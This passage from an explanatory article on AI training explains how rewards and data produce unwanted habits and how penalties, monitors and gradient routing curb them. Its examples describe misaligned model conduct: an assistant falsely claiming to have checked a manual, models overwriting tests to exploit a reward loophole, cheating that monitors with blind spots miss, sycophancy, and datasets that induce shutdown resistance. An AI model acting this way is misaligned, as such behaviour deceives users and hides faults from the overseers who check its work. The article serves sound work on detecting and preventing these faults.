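|---|---|---|
| **Without the component, the rise disappears** | The component selected for the behaviour. Correct the reward. | The behaviour is a by-product relative to that component. Break the link between the behaviour and whatever earns the reward, or penalise the behaviour. |
| **Without the component, the rise remains** | The component favours the behaviour, but something else is enough to produce it. Correct both. | Look for the cause in other rewards and data. |

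If a reward and a set of fine-tuning examples are each enough to produce a habit, removing just one may change nothing. A team that tests them only one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither causes the habit, so it should also try removing both at once.

This check requires the training data, the reward and a lot of computing power, so usually only the developer can run it. Some open projects are exceptions. For example, the preference data for the Olmo 3 models, called Dolci, is public, and outside researchers have used it to repeat part of the training with their own changes.

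### Tracking the behaviour during training

Developers should also sample the model at intervals during training, on prompts where the reward applies and on prompts where it doesn't. OpenAI did this when it measured goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt. The samples show when a habit began and how far it has spread. If it began soon after the team added a reward, that reward is an obvious possible cause. If the reward also made the habit more common on prompts it never scored, that increase is a by-product relative to the reward, as with the goblin mentions in ordinary answers.

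Sampling takes little effort unless the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers, it takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Outsiders can compare released models this way, but they can't sample the versions in between, and they rarely know which prompts a reward covered.

### An assistant that claims to have checked the manual

Suppose a software company trains an assistant to answer support questions. Before reinforcement learning, 2% of its answers include the sentence "I have checked this against the manual", although it has not opened the manual. After reinforcement learning, 29% do. The company's specification forbids the assistant from claiming to have done things it hasn't, so the behaviour is unintended.

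The reward is the sum of two scores. The resolution score is 1 if the suggested steps fix a simulated fault and 0 if they don't. The tone score, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model that is given only the question and the answer. The team deletes the sentence making the false claim from 200 answers. This never changes the resolution score, but it lowers the tone score by 0.12 on average, whereas harmless rewording moves it by about 0.01. Adding the sentence to 200 other answers raises the tone score by 0.12. When the team repeats the training without the tone score, the rate stays at 2%. The tone score therefore selected for the false claim.

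The team also samples answers to general questions, which the tone score never covered. The claim became more common there too, rising from 0.1% to 0.8%, but stayed at 0.1% in the run without the tone score. In those answers, it is therefore a by-product relative to the tone score.

The 29% figure comes from the formula in the section on long answers, assuming that training reaches the best policy and that the claim is unrelated to anything else that affects the reward. With β = 0.04, an extra 0.12 of reward multiplies the odds of the claim by e^(0.12/0.04), or about 20. The model starts with 2 answers that make the claim for every 98 that don't. Training raises this to about 40 for every 98 that don't, and 40 out of 138 is 29%.

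Suppose the team had skipped these checks. Since nobody wanted the false claim, the engineers assume the reward had nothing to do with it. They find the sentence in some fine-tuning examples from human support staff who really had checked the manual. They delete those examples and start again, which lowers the initial rate to 0.5%. But the tone score still multiplies the odds by 20, so the rate climbs to 9%. If the company later trains that model for a second round with the same reward, the rate reaches 67%.

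The right fix is to correct the tone score. The reward model can't distinguish a true claim from a false one because its input doesn't include what the assistant did. The team therefore adds a log of the files the assistant opened to that input, and retrains the reward model until a false claim no longer raises the score.

| Rate of false claims | Before reinforcement learning | After one round | After two rounds |
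|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Examples deleted | 0.5% | 9% | 67% |
| Tone score corrected | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Deleting the examples was still useful, because the corrected score only stops the rise and does nothing about the 2% that the model had already learned. But deletion alone would have seemed to work only until the next round of training.

### Three mistaken inferences

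The engineers who deleted the examples inferred that, since nobody intended the claim, the reward didn't favour it. Developers are especially prone to this error because they know what they meant the reward to do. Deleting examples leaves the reward unchanged, so the behaviour comes back, and the team may respond by cleaning the data again. An unwanted behaviour that returns after every clean-up is a good reason to test the reward.

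The opposite error is to assume that the reward favoured any behaviour that training produced. An engineer who made this error might have rewritten the resolution score, which seems the more important half of the reward. The rate of false claims would still have reached 29%, and the change might have worsened a sound measure of whether the advice works. Likewise, a stricter judge would have changed nothing in Azarbal's experiment on honest programs.

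Correcting the wrong stage of training can also do harm. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to make a Llama model less sycophantic during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They subtracted a measure of sycophancy from the reward that DPO implicitly uses. But the model was already highly sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO had changed this only slightly. The correction brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO. A stronger correction lowered the model's scores on general tests without reducing sycophancy further.

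Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem with questionable fan fiction. They filtered such examples out of the preference data, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of these examples. They suspect that the model learned the habit there and that other preference data then strengthened it.

A third error is to infer that developers intended a behaviour because the reward favoured it. On learning about the tone score, a critic might accuse the support company of wanting its assistant to deceive customers, or a manager might decide that the assistant is working as designed and needs no repair, but neither conclusion follows. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In many of them, the system earned its reward in a way nobody wanted.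 In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations that made it appear to succeed. The editors chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens, but it does show that even experienced researchers can reward things by mistake.

Once developers know that a reward favours a behaviour, keeping the reward is evidence that they intend the behaviour. If the support company discovers the problem but keeps the tone score for another year because customers like the sentence, it can no longer easily call the false claims unintended.

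### Predicting what a model will learn from its data

Developers would save time if they could find unwanted behaviours in the data before training. Bhalla and colleagues tried this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Soubki and colleagues used to break a model's activations into features. Bhalla's team grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in Dolci's preferred answers than in its rejected ones. They expected DPO to strengthen those groups. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after.

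Their measurements accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (an R² of 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (an R² of 0.58), partly because many kinds were rare, often making up about 0.1% of the data, and so had little effect on the model.

The method also found that in some pairs the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, which Dolci's developers presumably didn't want. After DPO, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard tests, and the team found the same problem in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

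Like the covariance in the Price equation, these predictions rest on association. If preferred answers contain more tables, the method will predict more tables whether or not raters cared about them. The method is therefore good at finding behaviours likely to spread, but developers still need matched outputs to tell which ones the raters or the reward favoured.

The team then compared ways of keeping the model from learning unwanted behaviours, including filtering the data and subtracting a measure of the behaviour from the reward. They first targeted five formatting habits, such as bold text, emoji and tables, one at a time. Most methods also reduced the other habits, apparently because they acted on a general notion of heavy formatting. Only the subtraction method fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

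Behaviours confined to certain prompts were the hardest to correct. DPO had made the Llama model more likely to flatter users who asked about physics, to write questionable fan fiction, to recognise which benchmark a question came from, and to invent links when answering sensitive questions. The best available method reduced these behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

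An engineer who only reads the data will probably miss many side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to build 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets. Each makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The search favoured datasets that looked ordinary and gave little hint of the behaviour. When none of the examples in a dataset shows the behaviour, the increase is a by-product relative to the imitation loss.

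They asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Four failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions covering 64 datasets, and 63% were correct. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours and the study accepted any of them. When only the search's intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time, against 12.5% by chance.

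OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 86% of the time, or 57% on the stricter count. Most of the difference came from its frequent prediction that a model would resist shutdown, which 67% of the datasets did produce. Giving that answer every time would therefore have been slightly more accurate than the researchers' predictions. The 86% is weaker evidence of insight into the data than it looks, although the 57% is still far above chance.

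The datasets were meant to be hard to predict, so people may do better with ordinary ones. But the problem also occurs in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite a business skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after the model's release to have made it more dishonest. An engineer who finds nothing wrong in a dataset still has to sample the trained model, including on subjects the dataset doesn't cover.

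### Does a penalty work whatever the cause?

A penalty will often suppress an unwanted behaviour whatever produced it, so an engineer might object that the diagnosis is unnecessary. A large enough penalty makes training select against the behaviour, even if it began as a by-product. If the support team subtracted 0.24 from the reward for every false claim, each one would lower the assistant's reward by a net 0.12. The odds of a false claim would fall by a factor of 20, and the rate would drop from 2% to 0.1%.

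The right size for the penalty depends on how much the reward already favours the behaviour. A penalty of 0.12 would only cancel the gain from the tone score, leaving the rate at 2%. If the claim had not increased the reward, the same penalty would have cut the rate to 0.1%. The diagnosis is therefore useful even to someone who has already decided to use a penalty.

The support team also has the advantage of a log that reveals every false claim, whereas most detectors make mistakes. The researchers who studied the test-overwriting loophole measured how much such mistakes matter and compared penalties with screening, which removes flagged answers from the update. With a perfect monitor, the exploitation rate was about 0% under a penalty and 0.9% under screening. In both cases the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, so a penalty need not reduce performance.

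Screening may have done slightly worse because the monitor flagged only programs that failed the real tests. The model could still overwrite the test function in a correct program without being flagged, and did so increasingly often. Overwriting earned no extra reward there, since a correct program would have passed anyway, but it maintained the habit.

Imperfect monitors were less effective. In these experiments, a program that passed earned 3.5 points, while one that failed but had the right format earned 0.5. A detected exploit lost 3 points, leaving it with 0.5. If a monitor catches 90% of exploits, their average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5, or 0.8 points. That is more than an honest failure earns, so training can favour the exploit on problems that the model can't solve. In one of three runs with a 90% accurate monitor, the model learned to exploit the loophole. A penalty of 4 points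 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from an honest program each time the monitor flagged it by mistake.

False alarms interfere with learning because GRPO applies the penalty to the whole answer, including its sound parts. When the researchers used a language model as the monitor, it was right only about half the time during training. The penalty still gave some protection against the exploit, but the model being trained learned noticeably less about programming.

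They also tried inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model to exploit the loophole during training, then removing the instruction. The hope is that the model will associate the exploit with the instruction. Similarly, keeping the original instruction in Azarbal's experiment made special-casing rarer. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection on average, but some runs still learned the exploit almost completely.

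A penalty can also reduce performance when the behaviour is linked to something useful. For example, a model penalised for wrong guesses may make fewer right ones. It may instead encourage another fault, as when a penalty on length made a model overconfident.

Monitors with consistent blind spots are more dangerous than monitors that make random mistakes. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in several ways, with a monitor that recognised only one of them. Without a penalty, the model used the detectable method in most of its answers. A penalty eliminated that method, but the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed in about 26% of its answers. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. A developer who trusted the monitor would have concluded that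 the model no longer cheated.

Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and controls which parts of the model learn from it. They add two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to delete later. When the monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the set to be deleted. Other answers update both sets. They also train the set they will keep on separate programming problems that don't allow cheating.

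Deleting the marked set after training reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the team deleted the same set without having routed the flagged answers to it, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the drop to nearly zero depended on the routing.

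Undetected cheating seems to have stayed rare because the model was already earning the full reward by the detectable method, so other ways of cheating brought no advantage. Special-casing likewise brings no advantage when a model can solve the problem honestly. A penalty removes the reward for the detectable method, which makes undetected methods worth learning.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties failed in this way, so their results can't show how common such failures are. Gradient routing often left models worse at the task than a penalty did, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the deleted parameters. It can also fail to remove cheating if the undetected cases have little in common with what the model learns from the detected ones. The team therefore recommends weighing the risk of undetected cheating against the better learning that a penalty may allow. They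 add that developers with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. Routing also leaves the faulty reward in place, so a developer who later trained the repaired model on the same reward without routing would probably see the cheating return.
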